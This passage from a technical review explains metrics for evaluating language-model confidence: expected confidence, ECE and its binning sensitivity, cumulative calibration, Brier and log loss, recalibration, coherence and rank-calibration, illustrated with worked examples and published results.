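A better remedy is to obtain more distinct scores. When a model writes "95%", it also assigns probabilities to the digits it could have written instead. Merdjanovska and colleagues use these to compute an expected confidence:

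Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d), for d from 0 to 9

If the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, the expected confidence is 87 + 4 = 91. The formula treats the two digits as independent, which is an approximation because an interface usually gives the units probabilities only for the tens digit that the model wrote. *ConfTuner* (2025) instead computes a probability for each whole number from 0 to 100, which avoids the approximation if the model represents each number as one token.

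Expected confidence took 630 distinct values on SST-2 and more than 1,400 on each other dataset, compared with 8 to 12 for plain stated confidence. Its stepwise AUARC was 0.736, which is 0.023 higher than that of stated confidence. Averaging four stated confidences gave a slightly lower 0.734 and used about four times as much compute. On SST-2, a system could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of answers.

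That is slightly more than the 26% expected from random tie-breaking, so at this point the benefit seems to come from having more thresholds rather than from better ordering of the tied answers. AUROC, which gives tied pairs half credit, rose only from 0.661 to 0.670 over the four datasets, so the extra digits carry some information about correctness, but not much. When an interface doesn't provide token probabilities, averaging several stated confidences also breaks many of the ties, but it requires several calls to the model for each question.

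## Calibration: whether confidence matches the rate of correct answers

AUROC, rejection curves and cumulative distributions work for scores on any scale, but calibration matters only for confidences that serve as probabilities. Confidence is calibrated if, for every value c, a fraction c of the answers given that confidence are correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong and no confidence between 0 and 1 can match its outcome.

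*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) lists 82 calibration metrics. Much of the variety comes from the difficulty of measuring accuracy at each confidence value. Few answers share exactly the same value, so researchers have to estimate accuracy from answers with similar values.

### Independence from ranking

A constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy is calibrated, but it cannot rank correct answers above incorrect ones, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also notes.

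Calibration can also get worse while the ranking stays the same. Suppose a model's confidences are calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we square each of them. Squaring preserves their order, so AUROC and every rejection curve are unchanged. But answers with a new confidence of 0.25 are correct half the time, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy is 1/6, or about 17 percentage points.

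Calibration also depends on which answers are in the set. If a model is right on 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, a constant confidence of 0.6 is calibrated on an equal mix but off by 30 percentage points on each half. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) uses the set of all wrong answers as its example, where any confidence above zero is too high. This example is weak because nobody can pick out the wrong answers in advance. Differences between topics or levels of difficulty are more serious, since a user may ask about only one topic.

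### Expected calibration error

The most common metric, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into bins by confidence. In each bin b it compares the average confidence, conf(b), with the share of correct answers, acc(b), and weights the gap by the number of answers n_b:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

With two bins of equal width, the upper bin of the ten-answer example holds the seven answers with confidences from 0.60 to 0.95, which average 0.793. Under score A, six of the seven are correct, a rate of 0.857, so the gap between accuracy and average confidence is 0.064. The lower bin holds the other three answers, with an average confidence of 0.30. None of them is correct under score A, so the gap is 0.30. The ECE is 0.7 × 0.064 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.135. Under score B, five of the upper seven and one of the lower three are correct, and the ECE is 0.065.

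A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its average confidence. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Score A is slightly underconfident in the upper bin and overconfident in the lower one.

The result depends heavily on the bins:

| Bins | ECE of score A | ECE of score B |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Two | 0.135 | 0.065 |
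| Five, values on an edge go to the upper bin | 0.235 | 0.145 |
| Five, values on an edge go to the lower bin | 0.275 | 0.245 |
| Ten, values on an edge go to the upper bin | 0.305 | 0.295 |
| One for each answer | 0.325 | 0.375 |

With one bin, ECE is the difference between the average confidence of 0.645 and the accuracy of 0.6. Overconfidence on some answers cancels underconfidence on others in the same bin, so wide bins can hide errors. Score A's confident mistake, for example, is hidden because it falls in an upper bin that is underconfident on average. Splitting the bins removes some of the cancellation but leaves fewer answers in each bin. With one answer per bin, ECE would be well above zero even for perfectly calibrated confidences, and in this example the order of A and B reverses.

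The two rows with five bins differ only in which bin includes confidences that fall exactly on an edge, such as 0.80. Papers seldom discuss this choice, even though models tend to state round numbers, which often lie on the edges.

Dai and Wang found that GPT-5.2's stated confidence on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, had an ECE of 0.082 with ten bins, 0.095 with fifteen and 0.102 with twenty. With ten equal-mass bins, which each hold about the same number of answers, its ECE was 0.051 and Llama 4 Maverick's was 0.078. GPT-5.2 was better calibrated under every binning scheme, but a reader who compared its twenty-bin figure from one paper with Maverick's equal-mass figure from another would conclude the opposite. When a model uses only about twenty distinct confidence values, a simple remedy is to give each value its own bin and merge the rarest ones.

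ECE can also be deceptively low when accuracy is high and confidence is uniformly high, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns. If a model is right 95% of the time and always states 99% confidence, its ECE is only 0.04, but it makes five times as many errors as its confidence implies.

### Bias in small samples

Even perfectly calibrated confidences have an ECE above zero on a finite test, because the accuracy in each bin varies by chance and the formula counts every deviation as positive. If the ten confidences in the example were perfectly calibrated, their two-bin ECE would average about 0.15. The ECEs of A and B are both lower than this, so neither is evidence of miscalibration.

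Larger tests have the same problem to a lesser degree. For a bin of m answers with accuracy p, the expected gap from chance alone is about

0.8 × √(p(1 − p) / m)

A perfectly calibrated model with an accuracy of about 80% in each of ten equally full bins gets an ECE of about 0.07 on 200 answers and about 0.02 on 2,000. Differences of a few hundredths between methods on a few hundred questions are therefore hard to interpret.

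Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias on simulated data for which they knew the true calibration error. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, and smaller with equal-mass bins than with equal-width bins. Their own estimator adds equal-mass bins until one more would make accuracy fall from one bin to the next. They also used each estimator to choose among three recalibration methods for ten image classifiers. Choosing by the standard ECE gave the best method for three classifiers, and choosing by the new estimator gave it for seven. They had to estimate which method was best, using curves fitted to the data. Their estimator also assumes that accuracy rises with confidence, which may not hold for a score that, like A, has its worst mistakes at the highest confidence.

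Another approach subtracts an estimate of the chance component from the squared gap in each bin. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that the number of answers required grows with the square root of the number of bins for this debiased estimator, but in proportion to the number of bins for the ordinary one. Researchers can also simulate the chance component. They keep the confidences, draw each answer as correct with probability equal to its confidence, compute the ECE, and repeat the process a few thousand times. If the observed ECE lies within the range of the simulated values, the test does not reject perfect calibration.

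### Cumulative differences

Bins are avoidable. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, sort the answers from least to most confident and add up the differences between outcome and confidence. With yᵢ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total after k answers is

C_k = (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ − cᵢ), for i from 1 to k

If the confidences are calibrated, the positive and negative differences balance and the graph of C_k stays near zero.

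| Confidence | A: outcome | A: C_k | B: outcome | B: C_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | wrong | −0.020 | wrong | −0.020 |
| 0.30 | wrong | −0.050 | correct | 0.050 |
| 0.40 | wrong | −0.090 | wrong | 0.010 |
| 0.60 | correct | −0.050 | correct | 0.050 |
| 0.70 | correct | −0.020 | wrong | −0.020 |
| 0.75 | correct | 0.005 | correct | 0.005 |
| 0.80 | correct | 0.025 | wrong | −0.075 |
| 0.85 | correct | 0.040 | correct | −0.060 |
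| 0.90 | correct | 0.050 | correct | −0.050 |
| 0.95 | wrong | −0.045 | correct | −0.045 |

The largest deviation from zero is 0.090 for A and 0.075 for B. The range, from the lowest point to the highest, is 0.140 for A and 0.125 for B.

The slope of the graph over any stretch of answers is their accuracy minus their average confidence. A falling line means overconfidence and a rising line means underconfidence, regardless of the line's height. Under score A, the graph rises by 0.140 over the six answers with confidences from 0.60 to 0.90. These are 0.6 of the total, so the slope is 0.140/0.6 = 0.23. All six answers are correct and their average confidence is 0.77, which gives the same gap of 0.23.

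The range is the safer of the two summaries. It equals the largest total miscalibration over any unbroken stretch of confidences, so it doesn't depend on where the sum starts. The largest deviation does depend on the starting point, and is 0.095 for both scores if we start with the most confident answer instead, while the ranges stay at 0.140 and 0.125.

The cumulative metrics have a simple yardstick for chance. For perfectly calibrated confidences in a large test, the largest deviation averages about 1.25σ and the range about 1.60σ, where

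σ = √(Σ cᵢ(1 − cᵢ)) / N

With 1,000 answers, σ is at most 0.016, so chance produces an average range of at most about 0.025. When confidences are calibrated, both metrics shrink towards zero as the number of answers grows. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove that binned errors don't shrink towards zero if the bins narrow so quickly that the number of answers in each stays bounded. They conclude that cumulative metrics should become the standard, partly because these have no bins that an analyst could adjust to get a better result.

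Gupta, Rahimi and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Neural Networks Using Splines*, use the largest deviation as a measure and call it the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) error. KS error should be small, unlike the KS statistic that compares the confidences of correct and wrong answers, which should be large for a useful score. Gupta and colleagues show that KS error equals the expected gap between confidence and accuracy if a model is overconfident at every confidence level or underconfident at every level. One image classifier they tested had a KS error of 5.5% and an accuracy of 92.4%, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 98%.

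When a model is overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others, the differences partly cancel, so the cumulative metrics are lower than the average gap. A score that switches many times along the scale could look almost calibrated. When stated confidences are tied, the order of the tied answers affects the graph between the first and last of them. Reading the graph only at the end of each group of ties avoids this problem.

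### The Brier score

The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, needs no bins:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Score A gets 0.158 and score B gets 0.208, so A is now ahead, although B has the lower ECE with two, five or ten bins.

To see why, suppose answers with confidence p are correct with probability q. Their expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

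The first term is zero only when p = q, so reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. This makes the Brier score a strictly proper scoring rule. ECE isn't one, since a model can get an ECE of zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, even if it could produce more accurate probabilities for individual answers.

The second term remains even if the confidence is exactly right. It is small when answers with the same confidence are nearly all correct or nearly all wrong. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the split for a whole set of answers. If a share w_k of them has confidence p_k and accuracy q_k, then

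Brier = Σ w_k(p_k − q_k)² + Σ w_k q_k(1 − q_k)

The first sum measures calibration and the second measures refinement. Lower is better for both. Some papers write refinement as uncertainty minus resolution. Uncertainty is acc × (1 − acc), where acc is the overall accuracy, and resolution is the variance of q_k between groups. With the two bins used for ECE, the ten-answer example splits as follows.

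| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration term | 0.030 | 0.005 |
| Refinement term | 0.086 | 0.210 |
| Sum of the two terms | 0.116 | 0.214 |
| Actual Brier score | 0.158 | 0.208 |

Score A is worse calibrated in these bins, but it separates correct from wrong answers much better at the 0.5 boundary, and that outweighs the difference in calibration.

The terms don't add up to the actual Brier scores because confidences vary within each bin. For instance, Score A's confident mistake has a confidence of 0.95, but the split treats it as 0.793. Removing the bins doesn't help, because if every answer has its own confidence, each q_k is 0 or 1, the refinement term is zero and the whole score counts as miscalibration. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that the split was accurate to within 0.001 for a probe, whose values were tightly grouped within bins, and off by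 0.003 to 0.006 for stated confidence. The probe also had a lower calibration term, close to zero, and higher resolution.

Because the Brier score combines two properties, a low value isn't proof of good calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) interprets a low value as good calibration. It tested 15 models three times on 200 private, four-option multiple-choice questions covering spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, word lookup in well-known texts, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103, and five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%.

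That baseline doesn't separate calibrated from miscalibrated models. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.25. The study's signed gap, average confidence minus accuracy, bears more directly on calibration. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident by this measure on all four kinds of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's poor Brier score of 0.367 came mostly from overconfidence on spatial and word-lookup questions.

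Accuracy also limits comparisons between models. Stating the overall accuracy on every answer gives a Brier score of 0.24 if 60% of answers are correct and 0.09 if 90% are. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) uses a skill score that measures the improvement over this reference:

skill = (Brier_ref − Brier) / Brier_ref

Score A has a skill score of 0.34, and score B has a skill score of 0.13. A skill score of zero means the confidences are no more useful than the overall accuracy alone. The paper describes the skill score as a measure of the signal in the confidence, which is more accurate than calling it a measure of calibration.

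### Log loss

Log loss is also strictly proper. It averages −ln(c) over correct answers and −ln(1 − c) over wrong ones, so it penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. Score A has a log loss of 0.573 and score B has 0.587, and A's single mistake at 0.95 accounts for more than half of its total. If the top confidence in both orderings were 0.99 instead of 0.95, A's log loss would rise to 0.734 and B's would fall to 0.583. A would still have the better Brier score, at 0.166 compared with 0.208.

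A wrong answer with a confidence of 1 makes log loss infinite. Such answers are common when models state their own confidence. In Dai and Wang's experiments, only 79% of the answers to which Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 were correct. Researchers can cap the confidence to keep the loss finite, but the loss then depends on the cap. Each such mistake has a loss of 4.6 with a cap of 0.99 and 6.9 with a cap of 0.999. The Brier score avoids this problem because its penalty for an answer is at most 1. The appropriate penalty depends on how much harm a confident error does, and scoring rules built from the losses assigned to errors and abstentions make that choice explicit.

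### Turning scores into probabilities

To measure the calibration of a score such as semantic entropy, researchers use held-out answers to fit a function that turns the score into a probability, then test the function on other answers.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters to the uncertainty score u:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(a·u + b))

If a is positive, higher uncertainty always means lower confidence, so the order of the answers and the AUROC stay the same. The method has only two parameters, so it needs little data, but it can't correct a relationship of a different shape.

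Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting function that never decreases as the raw confidence rises. It sorts the outcomes by confidence, then averages neighbouring groups wherever the more confident group has lower accuracy. For score A, it assigns 0 to the three least confident answers and 6/7, or 0.857, to the other seven. For score B, it assigns 0 to the least confident answer, 0.5 to the next six and 1 to the three most confident.

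Both scores now have an ECE of zero on these ten answers. The Brier scores, which consist entirely of refinement, are 0.086 for A and 0.150 for B. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two answers, but it creates ties, which raise the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.88 for A and to 0.81 for B. These gains come partly from fitting and testing on the same answers. On new answers, the ECE would no longer be zero, and the ties could lower the AUROC.

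Gupta and colleagues sort the answers by confidence, plot the running total of correct ones and fit a smooth curve. They use the curve's slope as the new confidence, because the slope at any point is the local accuracy. Their fits don't force the slope to rise with the original confidence, so this method can change how the answers are ranked.

Vashurin and colleagues call their two conversions, one binned and one monotonic, performance-calibrated confidence. The monotonic one is a form of isotonic regression with sloping segments instead of flat steps, which avoids most ties. They compared both with linear scaling, which rescales the raw scores to between 0 and 1, and quantile scaling, which uses each score's rank. For almost all uncertainty methods, both conversions had a lower mean squared error between confidence and answer quality than the two scalings did. The monotonic conversion had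 about the same PRR as the raw scores.

The improvement in that comparison comes from the conversion, since the uncertainty methods stayed the same. Linear and quantile scaling don't use answer quality, so they can be calibrated only by luck. Quantile scaling spreads confidence evenly from 0 to 1, with an average of about 0.5, so a model that is right 90% of the time will have an ECE of at least about 0.4.

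ECE after any conversion therefore partly measures the conversion. With enough held-out data, isotonic regression would turn a random score into a nearly constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy, and its ECE would be close to zero. Conversion can also make a useful score look badly calibrated. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) converts models' self-ratings by setting each model's lowest rating to 0 and its highest to 1. If a model only gave ratings from 6 to 10, a rating of 8 would become 0.5, regardless of how often answers with that rating were correct. Dai and Wang apply a linear rule to scales with different endpoints, so a stated 80 becomes 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 100 but 0.5 on one from 60 to 100. The rule treats the bottom of every scale as a probability of zero. Their prompt described the bottom as "no confidence at all", which on a four-option question could reasonably mean 25%,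 the accuracy of random guessing.

For scores that are already probabilities, such as P(True) and stated confidence, the raw ECE is informative because users would see those values. Other scores have to be converted to probabilities before ECE can be computed. They can be compared fairly by fitting the same kind of conversion function to each method on the same held-out answers, then reporting the ECE on new answers along with the Brier score or AUROC. Rank-calibration avoids the conversion by requiring only that lower uncertainty go with higher expected quality.

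### Coherence

Calibration is about whether confidences match outcomes, and coherence is about whether they are consistent with one another. A constant confidence of 0.6 may be calibrated over the answers a model gives, but if the model gives two incompatible answers to the same question on different runs, their probabilities add up to 1.2. Matta and colleagues give the example of confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 in two answers that can't both be right. Someone who bought a bet on each answer at those prices, with each bet paying 1 if its answer is right, would spend 1.70 and get back at most 1.

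They argue that confidence has to obey the laws of probability before anyone can treat it as a belief, and that calibration doesn't test this. In one of their tests, a model answers a two-step question and then, separately, answers only the second step, given the correct result of the first. They reason that the second step alone is logically easier, so the model's confidence in it should be at least as high as in the full question.

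The main experiment used the model Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking and 1,500 such questions. Confidence was the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed with one another. It was lower on the easier task for 31% of the questions. For five other models, this figure ranged from 14% to 40%, but the reported standard errors imply that only about 14 to 40 questions were usable for each. Stated confidence was lower on the easier task only 4.9% of the time, mostly because it was close to 100% on both tasks. It did badly on another test, in which Matta and colleagues added up the stated confidences in all the different answers to one question. The total differed from 1 by about 5 on average.

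Part of the 31% is probably sampling noise. If a model's true rate of agreement were 80% on the full question and 85% on the easier one, estimates from 16 samples each would be in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. Matta and colleagues also acknowledge that a violation may come from the estimate of confidence rather than the model's beliefs, because agreement between samples need not equal belief.

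A more basic objection is that giving the model the first step needn't raise its confidence if it was wrong about that step. Suppose the question asks for the capital of the country where a singer was born. A model that wrongly believes the country is France may be 95% confident in "Paris". Told that the country is Burkina Faso, it may be only 60% confident in its answer. The second task is easier to get right, but a coherent person could hold both levels of confidence. The 31% therefore includes both real incoherence and confident mistakes about the first step.

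The evidence is also mixed on whether better calibration leaves coherence unchanged. When Matta and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to think step by step, its calibration error fell from 0.271 to 0.212. The model's sensitivity to paraphrased questions hardly changed, but the mismatch between its confidence on a two-step question and the product of its confidences on the two steps fell from 0.244 to 0.144.

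Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, uses a test that avoids the problem with the first step, because it sums over every possibility z:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

Each item gives a model some records, such as an inspection log for a faulty machine. Separate prompts then ask for the probability of an event, the probability of each possible hidden cause, and the probability of the event given each cause. Multiplying the last two for each cause and adding the results gives a second estimate of the event's probability. On 90 items, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from these sums by less than 2 percentage points on average. Potash repeated some items in three wordings to separate unstable answers from lasting inconsistency, which he found in four of seven models, including a small amount in GPT-6.1 Sol. *Beyond Calibration* (2026), reviewing earlier tests, reports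 that GPT-5 has almost no difficulty satisfying another identity, that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1.

These probabilities concern events described in a prompt, not the correctness of a model's own answers, so the results don't directly contradict those of Matta and colleagues. But they show that incoherence varies greatly between models. In all seven models, larger inconsistencies were associated with larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Some of this correlation is automatic, because two estimates that disagree can't both be close to the truth. But a developer can measure the disagreement without labelled data, and so use it to find unreliable probabilities when calibration can't be tested.

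## Graded quality and long answers

AUROC, ECE and the Brier score require each answer to be labeled correct or wrong. This works for a date or a name, but not for longer answers that are partly right. If a model writes a biography with twenty statements, eighteen of them true, labeling it correct ignores the two errors, and labeling it wrong treats it the same as a biography that is entirely false. Translations and summaries have the same problem, since most are neither perfect nor useless.

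Researchers can either give the whole answer a quality score, usually between 0 and 1, or split it into statements and label each one. The quality score is often the same similarity measure that would otherwise produce a binary label, but without the cut-off. Even on short answers, a cut-off can change the ranking of methods. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to write titles for research papers from their abstracts. The titles' word-overlap scores were less concentrated near 0 and 1 than those of trivia answers, so a cut-off would give different labels to many titles of nearly equal quality.

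### Rejection curves and pairs

A rejection curve needs only one change to accept graded quality. It plots the average quality of the answers kept, instead of their accuracy:

quality(t) = (total quality of answers with confidence ≥ t) / (number of answers with confidence ≥ t)

Suppose a model produces five translations and, ranked from most to least confident, their qualities are 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Keeping the first one, two, three, four or all five gives average qualities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, and the mean of these is 0.76. Sorting by true quality would give 0.77 and a random order 0.60 on average, so the PRR is (0.76 − 0.60)/(0.77 − 0.60), or 0.94.

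Vashurin and colleagues chose this approach for their benchmark because it needs no quality cut-off, and because it is hard to tell from a rank correlation how much a user gains by rejecting answers. They rated summaries and translations with several quality measures, and the choice of measure still affected the results. On translations rated by COMET, a model trained to score translations, no uncertainty method was clearly best. With AlignScore ratings, methods based on agreement between samples were clearly best. These methods and AlignScore both rely on models that judge whether one text supports another, so shared mistakes may explain part of that lead.

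They also grouped outputs from all their question-answering, translation and summary tasks by length. The table shows the PRR for three of the seven groups, with AlignScore as the quality measure.

| Score | 1–2 characters | 86–138 characters | 211–1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Average agreement between samples | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

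Sequence probability was the best of these three on the shortest outputs and the worst on the longest. However, the shortest outputs came largely from multiple-choice questions and the longest from other tasks, so the groups differed in more than length.

AUROC needs two classes, so it can't use graded quality directly. The C index, a measure from medical statistics, can. It is the fraction of pairs of answers differing in quality in which the better answer has the higher confidence, with ties in confidence counted as half. Nine of the ten pairs of translations are in the right order, so their C index is 0.90.

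Walz, Eberl and Gneiting (2025), in *Assessing Monotone Dependence*, add the coefficient of monotone association (CMA), which gives a pair more weight the further apart its answers are in the quality ranking. The only misplaced pair of translations are neighbours in that ranking, so the CMA is higher, at 0.95. Both measures equal AUROC when quality has only two values. For continuous quality, Walz and colleagues prove that

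CMA = 6 ∫ α(1 − α) × AUROC_α dα, for α from 0 to 1

where AUROC_α is the AUROC after labelling the worst share α of the answers "wrong". CMA is thus an average of AUROC over every cut-off, with the most weight near the median and very little at the extremes. For the five translations, a cut-off between 0.7 and 0.8 gives an AUROC of 0.83, the other three possible cut-offs give 1, and the weighted average is again 0.95.

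The C index and CMA use only the order of the quality scores, whereas a rejection curve also uses their size. The curve is more informative if a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 represents as much improvement as a rise from 0.8 to 0.9, but few automatic measures of text quality come with evidence that their scales work this way.

### Rank-calibration

Huang and colleagues wanted a metric that resembles calibration but works for any range of scores and any quality measure. Their condition, rank-calibration, is that answers with lower uncertainty have higher quality on average. Let A be the quality of an answer and U its uncertainty. The expected quality at uncertainty level u is

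reg(u) = E[ A | U = u ]

If quality always falls as uncertainty rises, an answer among the 10% least uncertain also belongs to the 10% with the highest expected quality. The rank-calibration error (RCE) is the average gap between these two positions:

RCE = E_U [ | Pr_U′( reg(U′) ≥ reg(U) ) − Pr_U′( U′ ≤ U ) | ]

Here U′ is the uncertainty of a second, independently drawn answer. The first probability is the share of answers whose expected quality is at least as high as this answer's, and the second is the share whose uncertainty is no higher than this answer's.

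Suppose a score has five levels of uncertainty, each with a fifth of the answers, and the average qualities of the answers at the five levels equal the qualities of the five translations.

| Uncertainty level | Share with uncertainty no higher | Expected quality | Share with expected quality at least as high | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
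| 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

The RCE is the average gap, 0.08. It comes entirely from levels 2 and 3, which are in the wrong order.

Most real scores take too many values to estimate quality directly at each one. Huang and colleagues therefore sort the answers by uncertainty into 20 bins of equal size and compute the average quality and average uncertainty in each. For every bin, they find the share of the other bins with quality at least as high and the share with uncertainty no higher, then average the absolute difference between the two shares over all bins. Leaving out the bin itself changes the result slightly, from 0.08 to 0.10 when the five levels are used as bins.

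When answers are labelled only correct or wrong, a score is rank-calibrated if and only if some strictly decreasing function turns it into a calibrated probability. Beyond this, RCE and ECE are unrelated. Huang and colleagues prove that for any two values greater than 0 and at most ½, some confidence score has the first as its RCE and the second as its ECE.

They tested six scores on GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models, using trivia, search-engine questions, reading comprehension and the paper titles. The table gives the RCE (lower is better) of five scores for GPT-3.5. ROUGE-L and METEOR both measure overlap with the reference, but they account for word order differently. Eccentricity measures how widely the sampled answers scatter.

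| Score | Trivia, ROUGE-L | Trivia, METEOR | Reading, ROUGE-L | Paper titles, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.038 | 0.146 | 0.037 | 0.056 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.059 | 0.209 | 0.100 | 0.113 |
| Average disagreement between samples | 0.126 | 0.131 | 0.270 | 0.130 |
| Eccentricity | 0.151 | 0.156 | 0.222 | 0.278 |
| Stated confidence | 0.181 | 0.194 | 0.168 | 0.289 |

With ROUGE-L as the quality measure, sequence probability did best on all three tasks. Huang and colleagues describe the ranking of methods as robust to the choice of measure, but their full results only partly support this. Replacing ROUGE-L with METEOR on trivia moved semantic entropy from second place to last. RCE needs no cut-off, but its results still depend on how researchers measure quality.

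Rescaling a score can't lower its RCE if the order of the answers stays the same. Huang and colleagues instead used half the data to find the average quality in each bin, then gave each answer in the other half its bin's average as a new score, which can change the order. For semantic entropy on trivia questions, the RCE fell from 0.059 to 0.026 with ROUGE-L and from 0.209 to 0.047 with METEOR.

### What rank-calibration leaves out

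RCE depends only on the order of the expected qualities, so an uncertainty score can do well on it even if those qualities barely differ. If the five qualities in the example were 0.61, 0.59, 0.60, 0.58 and 0.57, the RCE would still be 0.08. But if each answer is either right or wrong and the qualities are the shares of answers that are right, the AUROC would fall from 0.78 to 0.51. Rejecting the most uncertain fifth of the answers would raise accuracy from 59% to only 59.5%, compared with a rise from 60% to 70% with the original qualities.

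In a small test, sampling noise would usually scramble the order of such similar bins, which would reveal the problem. With 20 bins, a completely scrambled order gives an estimated RCE of 0.35 on average. With enough data, however, even a tiny but steady decline in quality across the bins gives an RCE near zero. Papers that report RCE should therefore also report the average quality in each bin, or a metric such as PRR that reflects the size of the gain.

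Ties cause a stranger problem. For a useless score that takes a few distinct values with probabilities p_k, a proof in the appendix of Huang and colleagues' paper gives

RCE = (1 − Σ p_k²) / 2

A useless score spread over very many values has an RCE close to ½. One that gives 90% of answers the same value has an RCE of 0.09, and one that gives every answer the same value has an RCE of exactly 0. But if software splits identical scores into 20 bins, chance differences in quality between the bins produce an estimated RCE of about 0.5. This may explain why GPT-3.5's stated confidence, which takes few values, had an RCE of 0.487 on the search-engine questions.

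The RCE estimate also depends on test size. On trivia with ROUGE-L, the RCE of semantic entropy was 0.059 on the full dataset and 0.098 on a fifth of it, probably because noisier averages put more bins in the wrong order. Values from tests of different sizes therefore aren't comparable, although the order of the leading methods held and Huang and colleagues call the results fairly stable. They acknowledge that the estimate still needs a thorough statistical analysis, and *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025), a review of the field, repeats the criticism. Walz and colleagues, who also apply their measures to uncertainty scores for language models, provide this analysis for the C index and CMA, including significance tests for comparing two scores on the same answers, which is a practical reason to prefer those measures for ranking methods.

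### Evaluation by claim

A reader can't tell from an average quality of 0.9 which parts of a biography to distrust. Claim-level evaluation splits the answer into short statements, labels each one true or false, and tests whether the false statements have higher uncertainty.

Vashurin and colleagues automated this for biographies of 100 famous people. A language model writes each biography, and GPT-4 splits it into claims and matches each claim to the tokens that express it. GPT-4 then labels each claim as supported, unsupported or unknown. The evaluation excludes unknown claims and the roughly 5% that GPT-4 can't match to tokens. In a manual check, GPT-4's labels were right for 98% of 97 English claims and 89% of the Arabic, Russian and Chinese ones.

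Token-based scores are easy to apply to individual claims, since a claim's probability is the product of its token probabilities. Sampling-based scores are harder to adapt because another sampled biography may not mention the same fact. Claim-conditioned probability was the best method in most of the tests. It counts likely alternatives at each token only if they would change the claim's meaning. On 2,499 English claims by Mistral 7B, it had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for the claim's probability and 0.62 for P(True).

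The unit of evaluation changes these figures even if the text stays the same. If each answer has twenty claims, and each claim is right 95% of the time independently of the others, only 36% of the answers are free of errors. The error rate is then 5% per claim but 64% per answer. The unit also affects uncertainty scores. A long line of items has a lower sequence probability than a short one and is also more likely to contain an error, so sequence probability can rank lines well without identifying which items are wrong.

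Researchers must also decide whether to rank claims across all biographies or within each one. As with pooled questions, ranking all claims together partly measures how well a score separates hard biographies from easy ones. Only ranking within each biography tests whether the score can help a reader find the doubtful sentences.

Claim labels don't penalise omissions, so a model can improve its results by writing only safe statements. Splitting answers into claims also works poorly on some texts. When Müller and colleagues tried it on scientific answers, they often got tens to hundreds of trivial or irrelevant claims per answer, each needing its own check.

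### 685,000 scientific responses

Müller and colleagues therefore labelled only the final result of each response. They tested 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models on eight question sets, five multiple-choice and three arithmetic, using 250 questions from each. The sets ranged from school science to graduate-level physics, chemistry and biology. Each multiple-choice question became four prompts, one per option, and the model had to say whether that option was correct. The models reasoned step by step and answered each prompt ten times. Each model was meant to give 50,000 judgements and 7,500 arithmetic answers, but one gave 5,000 fewer because of cost.

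The study compared the calibration of four scores. The share of the ten responses that gave the same answer was the most reliable, and it fell on harder questions as accuracy did. Stated confidence had no meaningful relation to correctness in instruction-tuned models, and P(True) generally had none. Some reasoning models, especially OpenAI's gpt-oss family, did better with stated confidence on hard questions. Claim-conditioned probability, applied here to whole responses, fell towards zero as responses grew longer because, like sequence probability, it is a product over tokens.

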